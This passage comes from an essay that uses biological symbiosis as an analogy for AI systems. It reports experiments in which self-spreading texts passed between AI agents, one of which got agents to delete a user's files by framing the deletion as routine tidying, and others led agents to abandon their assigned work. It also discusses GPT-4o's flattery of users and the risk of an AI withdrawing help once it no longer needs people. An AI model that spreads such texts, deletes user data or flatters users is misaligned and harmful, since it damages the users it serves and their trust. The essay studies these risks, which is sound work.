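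In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and one of them started with a text that could spread between agents. In another, agents met in pairs and then lost all memory of the conversation, so an idea survived only if an agent had saved it to a file. Agents that saved a text calling for an action in the file containing their basic instructions passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that saved it elsewhere. Like a disease, such a text spreads if each carrier passes it to more than one other agent on average. A carrier would have to meet at least two agents at the 55% rate, or at least six at the 17% rate.

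Among AI agents, harmful beliefs generally spread less well than harmless ones. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted a passion for whales and passed it on, but they did not adopt a belief in AI supremacy. That belief did spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash. Some texts also lost their original message from one meeting to the next but kept spreading just as easily, and they often turned into something the agents found more acceptable.

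This suggests a source of resistance that Douglas's argument about messages between AI systems leaves out. The agents are the hosts on this route, and developers have trained many of them to refuse harmful requests, so a pattern that would harm people can spread less easily even when no person has to carry it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to pass on any of the texts that called for an action, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as Haiku. Even a text that led agents to delete a user's files spread among Haiku agents, because it presented the deletion as routine tidying.

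A short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission. In many cases, an agent with the warning also persuaded a carrier to remove the text from its files.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried the same method on a copy they built of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but it produced no text that spread well by persuasion alone. They found several attempts at this kind of spread on the real Moltbook, but none was very successful. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traces the network's best-known viral episodes, including posts about agents becoming conscious, largely to human involvement. It classifies one episode as mixed because the topic declined only modestly when fewer people were steering the agents.

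Many of the successful texts in the experiments mentioned consciousness, persistence and "resonance", as Lopez's Spiral personas did. But texts that a model had just written, before any selection, contained most of these themes about as often. Models seem to associate the themes with spreading ideas, which makes it more plausible that many of Lopez's personas arose independently. The themes may still help texts spread a little, since harmful texts without them spread less well on average.

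Less is known about the route through training data. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (2026) collects stories that 12 models wrote when given the instruction "You are Sydney", the name of a Microsoft Bing chatbot persona that became famous in 2023. Most of the models were trained after that, and the method relies on their having learned about Sydney from text online. The imitation may not closely match the original, and someone has to ask for Sydney by name, so this is still far from a persona that returns without being prompted.

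### How far AI needs people

All these personas depended on a company to run the model behind them. Spores reduce a persona's dependence on any one company, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a model whose weights are public. In either case, people still have to keep the hardware working.

AI might take over much of the research that improves it and still have little independence in Mohseni's sense, because the inputs to AI can't replace one another. An AI that did all of a company's research would still stop running without electricity.

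Such an AI would still need at least four things that people supply:

- **Chips.** People run the factories that make them, and the mines and machine-makers that supply those factories.
- **Power.** People operate the power stations and maintain the grid.
- **Repair.** If 2% of a data centre's machines failed each month and nobody replaced them, about half would be gone in less than three years. A failure of the cooling system could stop the rest much sooner.
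- **Money.** Customers and investors pay for the other three.

Research ability could reduce some of these needs indirectly, for example by improving robots. It could also help with some of the failures in Lo and Zhao's model. If a flaw in shared weights disabled every copy of an AI model, another AI that could do research might help find and fix the flaw, though it could not replace a burnt-out electrical transformer.

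AI may also stop depending on some people long before others. The researchers who develop an AI are among those best able to tell whether it is behaving well. A company that employed fewer of them would lose some of its ability to check its AI, even if the AI still depended on electricians as much as before.

### Do people reward what benefits them?

As long as AI needs people's money and support, people can favour the systems that benefit them, but only if they can tell which ones do. Lo and Zhao call this ability "targeting accuracy" in their model. The history of GPT-4o shows why it may be low.

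In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it four days later because it flattered users too much. SMARTmania quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as admitting that the chatbot "glazes too much". *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that users who tested the update came back more often. If that unconfirmed claim is true, users rewarded the flattery with more use, and OpenAI corrected for this by withdrawing the update.

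Suppose users approve of 80 out of 100 flattering answers that don't help them, and 60 out of 100 blunt answers that do. A developer who trained the next model on their approval would get more flattery, even though users approved of most of the helpful answers.

The update did not start the wave of Spiral personas, since Lopez dates the wave's sudden growth to the beginning of April. Lopez mainly suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. Lopez also suspects a feature introduced on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past conversations, although it came slightly too late to explain the first surge.

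#### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days after users protested. The model could not have restored itself, so its return depended on people. The protests show that users wanted the model, but they don't show whether it had made their lives better.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. In *The Women Who Lost Their AI Boyfriends* (Seinfeld, 2026), one woman said it was "like having lost my husband". Grief like this shows how much a user had come to depend on the model, but dependence is weak evidence of benefit, as with the wasps that can't make eggs without *Wolbachia*. Some users may well have been better off with GPT-4o, especially if they had nobody else to talk to. Finding out would require comparing them with similar people who had never used it.

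Small (2026) reports in *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* that the second retirement went ahead although more than 21,000 people signed a petition against it. To explain the decision, OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. The company also faced several wrongful-death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o. A lawsuit can act as a sanction for harming users even when they were pleased, but usually only after someone has suffered serious harm. Some users cancelled their subscriptions because newer models flattered them less, which gives companies a reason to bring the flattery back.

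#### Companions removed in China

A government can also intervene when users reward the wrong thing. Chinese rules that took effect on 15 July 2026 forbid AI services from pandering excessively to users or encouraging emotional dependence that damages their real relationships. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer", 凤凰网, 2026) reports that at least two major platforms removed the humanlike companions their users had created on the same day the rules took effect. Users complained and some sued. Many said they were defending their intellectual property and denied being emotionally dependent.

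One of the users in the article, Cheng Yu, runs a hotpot restaurant and often works until almost one in the morning. Her AI companion comforted her after work and told her how to look after her cracked hands. This pleased her and may also have benefited her. Removing every such companion avoids having to judge which ones help, but people then lose the helpful ones along with the harmful ones.

### The conditions and their AI counterparts

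None of these cases shows an AI withdrawing help because it had worked out that it no longer needed people. GPT-4o stopped helping its users because OpenAI switched it off. Lopez thinks the Spiral personas were most likely an emergent pattern, not a deliberate plan. The agents in the *Mind Viruses* experiments came closest, since some of them abandoned their assigned work, but they did so because another agent had persuaded them with a text that researchers had bred for the purpose. These cases can't rule out such a withdrawal either, because none of the AIs in them could have managed without people.

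| Condition | Strength of the biological support | AI counterpart | Present direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is more likely when a symbiont can spread without its host doing well | Moderate. Algae in jellyfish and bacteria in amoebae fit, but a phage of *E. coli* did not | Personas that spread through posts, training data or other AI systems | Possible but rare. The Spiral wave has shrunk, while AI agents have more contact with one another |
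| Help is less secure when a partner needs the other less | Good for hosts that gave up symbionts, weaker for symbionts that left hosts | AI's need for human research, chips, power, repair and money | Still very high for physical supplies. Spores and public weights reduce dependence on any one company, but not on people |
| Help lasts longer when the partner rewards real benefit | Good. Soybeans penalize bacteria that supply no nitrogen, and cleaner fish cheat less when cheating has a penalty | Users' approval and payments, companies' decisions, lawsuits and regulation | Mixed. Users have defended systems that pleased them, and companies and governments have sometimes overruled them |
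| A symbiont can switch to harm when its circumstances change | Strong for some phages, but many symbionts have no such switch | An AI that stops helping once it no longer needs people | No example in these cases, and no AI yet in a position to provide one |
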